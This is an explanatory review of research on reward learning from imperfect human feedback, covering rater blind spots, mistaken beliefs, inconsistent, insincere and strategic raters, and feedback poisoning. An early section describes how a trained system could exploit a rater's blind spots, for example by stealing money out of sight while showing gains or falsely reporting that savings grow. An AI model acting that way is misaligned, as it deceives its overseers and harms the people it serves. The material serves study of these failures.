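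Giving the learner a model of what the rater can see sometimes solves the problem. In some of Lang and colleagues' examples, a learner with a model of what the rater believes when the output is blank can infer what she wants from her choices, even if that model is slightly off. In others, several goals fit her choices equally well, and a learner that settles on the wrong one can do arbitrarily badly. If the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, her impressions would be right on average even if she saw nothing, but Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic.

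### How training finds a rater's blind spots

The formula for C treats the teacher's accuracy as fixed, but in RLHF it depends on what the system has learned to do. Suppose a language model can answer a question in 1,000 ways, of which 50 are right. The rater approves every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones, so she misjudges 19 of the 1,000. But those 19 make up 28% of the 69 answers she approves. Training pushes the model towards answers she approves. If the 19 wrong ones are easier to produce than the right ones, the trained model may give little else, and her error rate on its answers could approach 100%. Her accuracy on answers from before training would not predict this.

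The teacher's blind spots therefore matter even if the learner seldom encounters them at first. Lang and colleagues describe several ways a system can exploit them. It can do harm where the teacher cannot see it and then show her the benefit, for example by stealing money out of sight and depositing it in view. It can also create a new blind spot by turning a camera or changing what the computer records. The paper's proofs cover only fixed blind spots, where the system can influence what the teacher sees only through its actions. They do not cover the harder case of a system that also reports on its own work, such as one that manages someone's money and assures that person the savings are growing.

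Raters also misread things in plain view. Lang and colleagues mention an early experiment in which people misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. Their model covers this too if what a rater "sees" means what she can understand. A programmer who can read every line of a long program but cannot follow it is in much the same position as the user who never saw the error message.

### When the teacher misjudges what the learner can do

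A rater who sees everything can still be wrong about the learner's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other, a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that copies the clip with small errors may go over the edge, either on the stretch shown or just after it. If the rater assumes perfect driving and picks the cliff road, the car may learn to take that road and crash. If she underestimates the car and picks the long road, the car becomes needlessly slow.

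Dandekar and colleagues argue that a rater should judge each clip by how it would turn out for the best learner that training can produce, which may be far from perfect. They also calculate how much the learner can lose when the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ. If she makes no random errors and the learner follows all her preferences, the loss is at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times her misjudgement.

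A test of the idea used a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200 each. How often the learner moved at random varied, and a simulated rater made an assumption about it. When the learner never moved at random, it averaged 7.9 points if the rater knew this and 3.5 if she assumed it did so half the time. When it did move at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 if she knew this and −8.5 if she assumed it never did. A correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, where the learner moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with a rater who assumed it never did (3.1) than with one who assumed the correct rate (1.5).

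The researchers then tested whether real people's beliefs about a learner affect their answers. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, while a control group saw no video. Everyone compared 15 pairs of clips in which a car drove the same route either quickly or more cautiously, without breaking any traffic laws. Participants who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving.

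The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of the two groups, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious of the two 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Still, the difference was systematic. A learner that ignored it would infer that the people who saw the crash care more about caution in general, when they may only have doubted this car. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them how the latest version behaves.

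### When the teacher is wrong about how the world works

A teacher's beliefs about the world can be wrong even if she sees the learner clearly and knows what it can do. If she thinks a safe shortcut is dangerous, she will steer a robot away from it, and the robot may conclude that she likes long routes.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised experiment with 211 people, most of them students. Participants helped plan routes for a cartoon elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Half of them read that the ground was stable and that walking along an edge was safe. The other half read that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not discover whether the description was true.

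Participants then gave feedback by picking the better of two routes, dragging points on a planned route to correct it, or placing obstacles that stopped the elf and forced it to plan again. The researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for stable ground or for slippery ground. People who believed that the edges were dangerous pushed the elf towards longer, safer routes. The part of this shift that the researchers could trace to participants' beliefs was about 0.6 standard deviations for people who saw a grassy map and about 0.3 for those who saw an icy one, but the difference was not significant.

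The instructions also affected feedback in ways that participants' stated beliefs didn't explain, so some people may have done what the text seemed to ask for. The descriptions were much blunter than most real misconceptions. Still, the experiment shows that changing people's beliefs changes their feedback even when their goal stays the same. A learner that assumes its teacher has accurate beliefs would wrongly attribute that change to a difference in goals. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier work in which ignoring such false beliefs led a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

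The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues had found that comparisons are more useful than demonstrations when a teacher is careless, but a teacher's misconception affects every kind of feedback she gives. Her feedback can also keep the misconception from being corrected. If she stops the robot every time it approaches the shortcut, neither of them will find out that the shortcut is safe.

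### Simulated mistaken teachers

Testing every new learning method on real people would be slow and expensive, and people's true goals are hard to check, so researchers often use simulated teachers, which used to be perfect. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark whose simulated teachers compare clips of behaviour and have a range of human failings. It scores learning methods on how well they perform with a good teacher and how well they withstand these failings. One teacher gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, which is a random error. Another gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning, which is a systematic error. Even a 10% rate of wrong answers led to poor performance.

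Several teams then built methods to clean up wrong answers. One method, RIME, compares each of the teacher's answers with its current reward model's prediction. It keeps answers that roughly agree with the prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it. This works well when up to 30% of answers are wrong at random, because correct answers follow a pattern that the reward model can learn, and random errors stand out against it.

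*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied *feature-dependent* errors, whose probability depends on what the clips show. Its simulated teachers made mistakes when two clips were very similar, or when the robot's movements differed greatly in force. Other teachers made mistakes on the pairs for which the learner's reward model's predictions were most uncertain, or combined these kinds of error. The table shows the average final scores of simulated walking and running robots trained with RIME when 30% of the answers were wrong. Higher scores are better.

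| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| on similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| where the learner is least sure | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| on a mix of both | 369 | 295 | 156 |

For two of the three robots, systematic errors hurt performance more than the same number of random ones. With 40% wrong answers, HalfCheetah scored 309 when the errors were random but only 2 when they fell where the learner was least sure. For Walker, systematic errors did no more harm than random ones, and often less. Each score is the average of only five runs, which varied widely, so small differences mean little. At an error rate of 10%, systematic errors were worse than random ones in 83% of comparisons.

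A denoiser built for random errors has no good way to detect systematic ones. If the teacher is wrong about a whole class of clips, the reward model can learn her mistake. Her wrong answers then agree with the model's predictions, so the denoiser accepts them, and it may even reverse her occasional right answers because they contradict the pattern. Where the reward model has no clear prediction, as in the third row of the table, the denoiser has no basis for flagging a wrong answer.

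Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to remove errors. At least one of the three did better than RIME in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped, so for some kinds of error, trying to remove them can be worse than leaving them in. SURF was often the weakest of the four methods. It uses its own reward model to label extra clips, which probably multiplies the teacher's mistakes.

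Some systematic errors are nearly harmless, however. Confusing two almost identical clips does little harm, because they deserve almost the same score. Li and colleagues found an example when they used AI models that can interpret images as teachers. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, which is close to chance. A learner trained on its answers still ended with a score of −201, where 0 would be close to perfect. Another learner, trained on answers with the same share of random errors, failed completely and scored −2,237. Most of the small model's mistakes were on pairs of images that looked alike, and it was usually right when the difference mattered.

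The researchers designed the error patterns behind these results, except for those of the AI models. Nobody has measured how often human teachers make each kind of mistake, and Li and colleagues name studies with non-expert users as a next step. Until then, an overall error rate is little help in judging whether a teacher is good enough to learn from. A teacher who is wrong 46% of the time about trivial differences can be more useful than one who is wrong 5% of the time, always about the same dangerous case.

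## Inconsistent teachers

A household robot puts wet pans away in a cupboard on Monday and hears "good", then does the same on Thursday and hears "no". Its owner may have misspoken on one of those days. Perhaps she was glad on Monday that the pans were off the floor, and now expects the robot to dry them first. Or the "no" may have come from her husband, who has always wanted the pans on the rack. In each case the robot has the same record of one approval and one disapproval. If the owner misspoke, it should wait for more feedback. If her standard has risen, it should follow the later remark. If two people want different things, more feedback won't settle the matter, because someone has to decide whose wishes count.

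### Two corrections that cannot both be true

The block-stacking learner described earlier treats every correction as true, so it cannot look for the cause of a contradiction. Suppose it can recognise that block A is red and block C is yellow, but not what colour block B is. The sentence "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks" can again express either the red rule (red blocks need a blue one beneath) or the blue rule (blue blocks need a red one on top).

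1. The learner puts A on B. The teacher says the sentence and points at the tower. A is red, so the move can only have broken the red rule. The red rule therefore applies, and B is not blue.
2. The learner takes A off and puts C on B. The teacher says the same sentence and points at the tower again. C is not red, so the move can only have broken the blue rule. The blue rule therefore applies, and B is blue.

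Each correction makes sense alone, but B cannot be both blue and not blue. The table shows what happens to a learner that starts 10% sure of each rule and 50% sure that B is blue.

| Rules that apply | At the start | After the correction on A, if the teacher never errs | After both, if she never errs | After both, if she sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| only the red rule | 9% | 90% | 0% | 32% |
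| only the blue rule | 9% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| both | 1% | 10% | 0% | 7% |

In the fourth column, the two corrections together have probability 0 whichever rules apply, so Bayes' rule requires dividing by 0 and gives no answer. This leaves the learner without even the beliefs it started with.

The last column shows the fix from Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*. Their learner observes that the teacher gave a correction, but has to infer whether it fits the latest move. In the table, the learner assumes that the teacher stays silent 10% of the time when she should correct, and corrects 5% of the time when she shouldn't. A correction then has a probability of 0.9 if it fits and 0.05 if it doesn't, so no explanation's probability falls to zero. The learner concludes that one of the two corrections was probably a mistake and waits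 for more evidence.

Any error rate above zero prevents the division by zero, but a learner that expects one false correction in a million is still practically certain after the first correction it hears. A realistic error rate slows learning. Suppose the learner knows all the colours and sees the teacher correct a red block on a yellow one. If it assumes she never errs, its belief in the red rule jumps from 10% to 100%. With the error rates in the table, its belief rises to 67%, and a second such correction brings it to 97%. If it expects her to miss a quarter of wrong moves and correct a quarter of right ones, it needs five corrections to pass 95%. It hears a correction only after a move that looks wrong to her, so a more cautious learner also makes more mistakes before it learns the rule.

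The calculations also get harder. The trusting learner could discard most combinations of rules and colours after each correction, which kept the exact calculation manageable. When every combination stays possible, there are soon too many to calculate exactly, so Appelgren and Lascarides kept only the most likely ones at each step.

They compared the two learners in the same kind of tower-building test as in 2020. When the trusting learner met a contradiction, it ignored everything it had heard about the current set of blocks and moved on to the next. With a simulated teacher who both missed errors and corrected good moves, at rates of 10% or 25%, it made far more mistakes than the learner that allowed for teacher errors. In a significant number of tasks, it never learned the rules and acted almost at random. The other learner mostly avoided this, but it had an advantage because the researchers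 told it the teacher's true error rates.

### How often people contradict themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. Ignoring ties, this is the expected rate if people had a favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time.

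Preferences that were strong the first time held up in 73.9% of cases, and slight ones in 58.6%, which is the pattern the noisily rational formula predicts. The sample is very small, but the researchers took the problem seriously enough to build their reward model on only 291 strong preferences out of 821 usable judgments.

Raters can also contradict themselves without making a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no preference to report. It cites a classic study of public opinion in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Other people form a preference on the spot, and the wording influences it, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks answer A in 75% of contexts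 has a weak preference for A, which a learner can reasonably use. But if her choice depends on which answer she reads first, the learner picks up an effect of the layout rather than her preference.

In two collections of ratings, raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. An error rate like the one in the tower example is based on the assumption that mistakes are random, so it would not correct for these biases.

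### Standards that rise as the learner improves

A teacher can also give opposite verdicts on the same action without contradicting herself. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. For two rounds, one group saw a dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw a dog avoid them by a detour, and a third saw a dog take the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants gave feedback on each step with a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

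For the first step of that round, the average response was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had been good. Advise, the learner from the previous section that counts approvals and disapprovals, assumes that a teacher's feedback on an action does not depend on how well the learner is doing. If a teacher praised the detour early in training and punished it later, Advise would treat the two responses as errors that cancel out, even though she wanted the dog to do better than before in both cases.

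Fading praise causes trouble for TAMER, a different kind of learner, which predicts how much feedback each action will earn in each situation and picks the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues tried to use TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward.

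Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot predicted 10 points for staying and 6 for driving. The teacher then gives staying a single reward of 1, so the robot lowers its prediction for staying, perhaps to 5.5, and driving now looks better. Although the teacher praised the right action, the robot stopped doing it because she praised it less than before.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a learner should treat feedback as a comment on whether an action was better or worse than usual. Reinforcement learning has a measure for this, the *advantage*:

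A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it acts as usual from s onward. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The table shows the feedback a teacher would give if she followed the formula exactly.

| What the learner usually does | V | Feedback for the worst action | For the middling one | For the best |
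|---|---|---|---|---|
| the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| the middling action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Teachers praise a beginner for a mediocre action but criticize an expert for the same action. They also praise the best action less as the learner adopts it, and eventually stop praising it.

Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback directly to change how likely the learner is to repeat the action. In simplified form, the change in the learner's parameters is

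step size × feedback × (direction that makes the action more likely) / (current probability of the action)

Dividing by an action's current probability keeps common actions from becoming more likely merely because they are chosen more often. Positive feedback of any size makes an action more likely, and zero feedback changes nothing, so weak praise does not undo earlier learning. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the learner settles on behaviour that no small change would improve. This holds even if the teacher is generally strict or generous, as long as she is equally strict or generous towards every action in a given situation.

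The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of its first step was about zero, yet people punished it. On average, they punished it slightly more than the dog that had slipped from good behaviour, though the difference was not statistically significant. People seem to judge an action partly against the learner's past behaviour and partly against the behaviour they ultimately want.

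On the wheeled robot, COACH, which allowed for the trainer's reaction time, learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques suited to COACH, so the test does not show how well COACH would learn from an ordinary owner.

A learner's performance also affects what kind of feedback people give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), 62 people watched six short videos of a robot arm making a salad, four of which contained a mistake. Thirty-two of them could either rate the robot's behaviour as good or bad or give it an instruction such as "move to left", and they marked the part of the video they meant. They tended to rate successes and to give instructions after mistakes. When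 a video contained a mistake, they also marked shorter stretches and spent more time on it. The other 30 typed comments in their own words, and they wrote more after mistakes but did not spend measurably more time.

The choice between a rating and an instruction therefore gives the learner information, which it misses if it models only the content of the feedback. The pattern had exceptions. More people simply gave a rating of "bad" when the robot poured dishwasher pods into the salad than when it made other mistakes. One explained that the robot lacked a concept, which a series of movement instructions could not teach. After the robot failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, another wrote "you'll get it next time", which a learner could mistake for approval. The videos were recorded in advance and the robot never improved, so the study shows how people respond to mistakes but not how their teaching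 changes over weeks with a robot that learns.

### How often raters agree

Language model developers usually collect judgments from many people, who often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues reported four years earlier, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

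How often raters agree depends heavily on the question. *PairPref* (2026) tests when a chatbot should apply a user's known preferences. Its two human raters agreed in 99.25% of 400 judgments on whether a preference was relevant to a situation, but only 62.0% of the time on exactly which replies were acceptable. The raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, and AI models that judged the same pairs agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. High agreement among models may only mean that they share biases.

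The study of research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any model trained on its labels could do. That limit is too low if the raters only make occasional mistakes. Each rater would then be right about 83% of the time, and a model that always picked the better report would agree with any one of them that often. If the raters instead want different things, no single model can satisfy them all.

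### One score for people with different aims

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what compromise results when a developer fits one reward model to everyone's choices. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who she is or which instructions she was following.

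In their main example, a chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college, and users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of −1 for the 80% of users who come from richer families and 20 for the other 20% (the values are invented). Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 3.2. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so a reward model based on the noisily rational formula scores leaving it out 1.4 points higher. The gap would be the same if the information had a value of 2,000 for a poor student, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares.

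Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, the reward model ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. Suppose 60% of raters rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one third, while the other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one third. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons on average, the detailed one 70% and the rambling one 20%. The reward model therefore scores the detailed answer highest, although most raters prefer the short one. Without the rambling answer, the short one would have scored highest.

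The detailed answer may be a fair compromise, but nobody chose Borda count as the way to decide. Borda count also rewards lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer rambling answers to detailed ones, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win.

When hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option, the reward model still ranks options by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

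They also tested a case in which the raters' instructions were the hidden context. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters had been told to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on the data and gave them pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%, because harmful answers to such prompts are often more helpful in the narrow sense.

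One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range for answers on which people's aims conflict. If the developer judges each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, the harmful answer gets the higher score for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness falls from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures concern the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

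### Weighting raters by reliability

Another approach treats disagreement mainly as error. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training gives a 3–2 vote the same weight as a 5–0 vote. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each comparison has a true verdict: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO uses the pattern of agreement among raters to estimate the true verdicts and how often each rater gives each verdict, depending on which one is true. It alternates between the two estimates until they stabilize.

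RGPO then drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable raters agree. An even split still gets a weight of 0.5. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous vote gets 0.88, and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. The weighting is therefore fairly mild, and dropping ties has a larger effect. The share of comparisons treated as ties rose from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other.

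The researchers used 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters from the MultiPref dataset and 11,824 by six raters from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so they used each judgment's position in the list to stand in for the rater, which probably made the estimates less accurate. They trained two small language models with three existing methods, with and without RGPO, and measured how often the resulting models beat a version of GPT-4 on two standard tests.

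RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, and the other four fell by about one percentage point or less. On the test that corrects for answer length, all 12 scores rose, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Two of the training methods gained between 0.1 and 3 points on that test. The third, SimPO, gained between 3 and 12 points, partly because it had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

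### When disagreement is not an error

Scoring raters by how well they agree with others does not distinguish a careless rater from one who wants something different. If four raters in five like technical explanations and the fifth likes plain ones, RGPO would treat the fifth as usually "wrong" and give her a low reliability score. If she opposed the others often enough, it would count her vote for the plain answer as evidence for the technical one. Huang and colleagues say that their true verdict is a statistical device and does not imply that one answer is objectively correct, but her preferences would still be discounted. The model's test scores would not reveal this, since beating GPT-4 on a general test is little evidence of how well the model serves people like her.

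The objection is strongest where people's needs or values differ, as with the Pell Grant, and weaker where a rater can be wrong. If one of five raters prefers an answer that misstates the law, ignoring her is reasonable. The agreement figures for research reports fit this distinction, since experts agreed more about law than about the arts. Keeping every minority view also has drawbacks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Judging answers by the bottom of their range gives nearly a veto to the raters who dislike an answer most. That is sensible for jailbreaks, but it would not help the poorer students, since richer users' dislike would still count against mentioning the grant.

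Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether raters agree with themselves before deciding what their disagreements with each other mean. A rater who gives the same answer a week later and when the question is reworded probably has a real preference, even if nobody shares it. A rater whose answers change may have no real preference, and the researchers would drop her answers or give them less weight. This would protect a rater who consistently prefers plain explanations when others don't. The check would not catch raters who understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both may answer consistently. Fitting a separate model to each would preserve a difference that a clearer instruction might have removed.

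## Insincere teachers

Most of the teachers so far have been honest, if sometimes wrong or inconsistent. An *insincere* teacher says something she does not believe. This is a separate matter from whether her aims are good. Appelgren and Lascarides warn that a malign user can teach a robot malign behaviour, and she can do so sincerely. If she wants the robot to trip the postman and tells it so, her feedback is an accurate guide to her wishes. Insincere teachers come in at least four kinds:

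- The *liar* wants the learner to go wrong. A burglar might tell a household robot that the back door should stay unlocked.
- The *strategist* shares the learner with other people and misreports her wishes to pull it towards them.
- The *careless rater* does not mind whether her answers are true. She may earn money for each comparison and click without reading.
- The *exaggerator* means well and overstates something to make a point.

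### Reversing a known liar

A teacher who always lies is as useful as one who always tells the truth, provided the learner knows which one it has. Information theory makes this exact. One *bit* is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. If the teacher is right with probability p, whichever answer is true, her answer carries

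1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. At p = 0.9 this is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or 0.53. At p = 0.1 the last two terms swap places, so the sum is the same, and the learner gets the 0.53 bits by reversing every answer. At p = 0.5 the result is zero. A learner that mistakes the liar for an honest teacher, however, is wrong 90% of the time.

A learner can also undo a lie about a quantity if the teacher always distorts it by the same amount. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) had eight language models play the adviser in a game from economics. The adviser knows a number, someone else acts on its advice, and the adviser does best if the action is higher than the number by a fixed amount. In theory, the adviser should answer vaguely. By default, the models added the fixed amount to the true number. A listener who has learned this habit can subtract the amount and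 recover the truth, so the adviser gains nothing. The paper cautions that the game gave the models no reason to be vague, so it does not show what they would do when vagueness would benefit them.

### Finding the liar

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed a learner that identifies liars while it is still working out what its teachers want. Several simulated experts compare clips of a simulated robot. Each expert sees different pairs, so the learner cannot put any one pair to a vote. It fits one reward model to all the answers, along with a trust value t for each expert. The chance that an expert prefers clip A to clip B is

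1 / (1 + exp(−t(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the noisily rational formula with t in place of b, except that t can be negative. If A is better by 3, an expert with t = 1 picks A 95% of the time, and one with t = −1 picks it 5% of the time. During training, an expert's trust value rises if her choices agree with the current reward model, tends towards zero if they are unrelated to it, and turns negative if they oppose it. When an expert with a negative value picks A, her choice counts as evidence for B.

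It is impossible to tell from the answers alone which experts are lying. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so three honest experts and one liar cannot be distinguished from three liars and one honest expert. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model at zero with equal trust in all experts, so the first adjustment follows the majority and later ones reinforce it. The table shows how often the learner reached the right goal in 200 runs, and its last column shows the results for a version that started from large random rewards.

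| Four experts | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 liar | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 liars | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the learner that started at zero found the right goal about 99% of the time when honest experts outnumbered liars. It did no better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it learned the opposite goal when liars were in the majority.

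The researchers then trained simulated robots with three honest experts and one liar. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their learner succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A learner that weighted all experts equally almost never succeeded. RIME, which reverses answers that strongly contradict its reward model, did about half as well as the new learner, though its designers did not build it for a person who is always wrong.

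A consistent liar was often more useful than an expert who answered at random. A simulated walking robot trained by two honest experts, two random ones and a liar scored 533 after 500 comparisons, but 263 when a third random expert replaced the liar. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and each score is an average of only five runs.

### Truthful until it matters

Reversal works only against someone who lies consistently. When one expert lied at random a quarter or half of the time, her trust value ended near zero or slightly above it, so the learner mostly ignored her answers instead of reversing them. A real liar would choose more carefully when to lie. Suppose a burglar poses as a helpful neighbour and gives a household robot 1,000 answers, of which 990 are honest and ten are lies about the back door. Because she is right 99% of the time, a learner with one trust value per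 teacher also believes her about the door. Reversing all her answers would correct the ten lies but make the 990 honest answers wrong.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single trust value cannot represent a teacher whose reliability depends on the situation. A separate value for each topic would help if the learner had another source of information about doors, but not against someone who lies only once. A liar can also adapt. If she knows the learner reverses her answers, she can mislead it by telling the truth, then go back to lying if it stops. Once the learner cannot predict which she will do, it can learn nothing from her answers.

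Some theorists therefore assume nothing about how a hostile teacher behaves and limit only how much of the feedback she controls. Hostile feedback is also a practical concern, since people can poison the feedback that developers use to train language models and so steer the models towards biased or harmful output. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who can read the whole dataset and then change any comparisons she likes, up to a share ε of less than half.

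In their setting, several machines act together and each has its own goal, which the learner must infer from comparisons. The learner first fits each goal with a method that sets aside the answers that fit worst. It then works out which goals remain plausible and looks for joint behaviour that leaves no machine much to gain by changing course alone. The researchers measure error as the total of those possible gains, and they prove two limits on it:

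- If the data cover all kinds of behaviour well, the error that the attacker causes grows almost in proportion to ε.
- If the data cover only one stable joint behaviour and what happens when a single machine departs from it, the error grows in proportion to √ε.

Reducing the hostile share from 4% to 1% therefore cuts the first limit to about a quarter of its size and the second to half. Collecting more data shrinks other parts of the error but not these, so the theory limits the damage but does not guarantee full recovery.

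These limits cover the false neighbour, because the attacker may choose which answers to change, but they loosen as the data become sparser. If only one answer in 1,000 concerns the back door, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can control all the learner's data about it. The proofs also assume that every reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the methods that achieve these two limits need an infeasible amount of computation. A third method keeps the √ε rate and needs less computation, but provides a weaker kind of stability.

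### Pulling a shared system towards one's own wishes

A strategist wants the system to work, but in her favour. Suppose three colleagues share an assistant that writes up their meetings, and each tells it how detailed the notes should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 3 and 7, and the assistant uses the average, which is 4. The third colleague says 10 instead, to raise the average to 5, which is closer to what she wants. The first responds by saying 0, which lowers it to 4.3, and the second then says 0 too. The assistant ends up using 3.3, the average of three false answers.

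If the assistant used the median, the middle answer, it would choose 3 and nobody would gain by lying. The third colleague is already above the middle, so saying 10 changes nothing, and saying less than 3 would move the result further from what she wants. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the first colleague, and the second already has what she wants. The disadvantage is that the median doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. If each person's dissatisfaction is the square of her distance from the result, the total is 17 at the median and 14 at the average of the honest answers.

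Raters have a reason to lie in comparisons as well as in ratings, since standard reward models follow the Borda count, which also rewards lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) compares raters to customers who misreport where they live so that a new facility will open nearby. It adds that people who give feedback repeatedly, such as users of a navigation app, have more opportunity to answer strategically than people who give it once.

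A strategic rater can also lie about qualities she does not care about. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that fits a chatbot with two raters, one who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The raters' combined satisfaction is 1 with A and 3/4 with B, so the learner should pick A. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, her false dislike cancels the other rater's preference, and the learner picks B because only accuracy counts. Her satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater's falls from 1/2 to 0. They also prove that, with one existing method, a single strategic rater in a large group can eliminate almost all of the group's possible benefit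 in this way.

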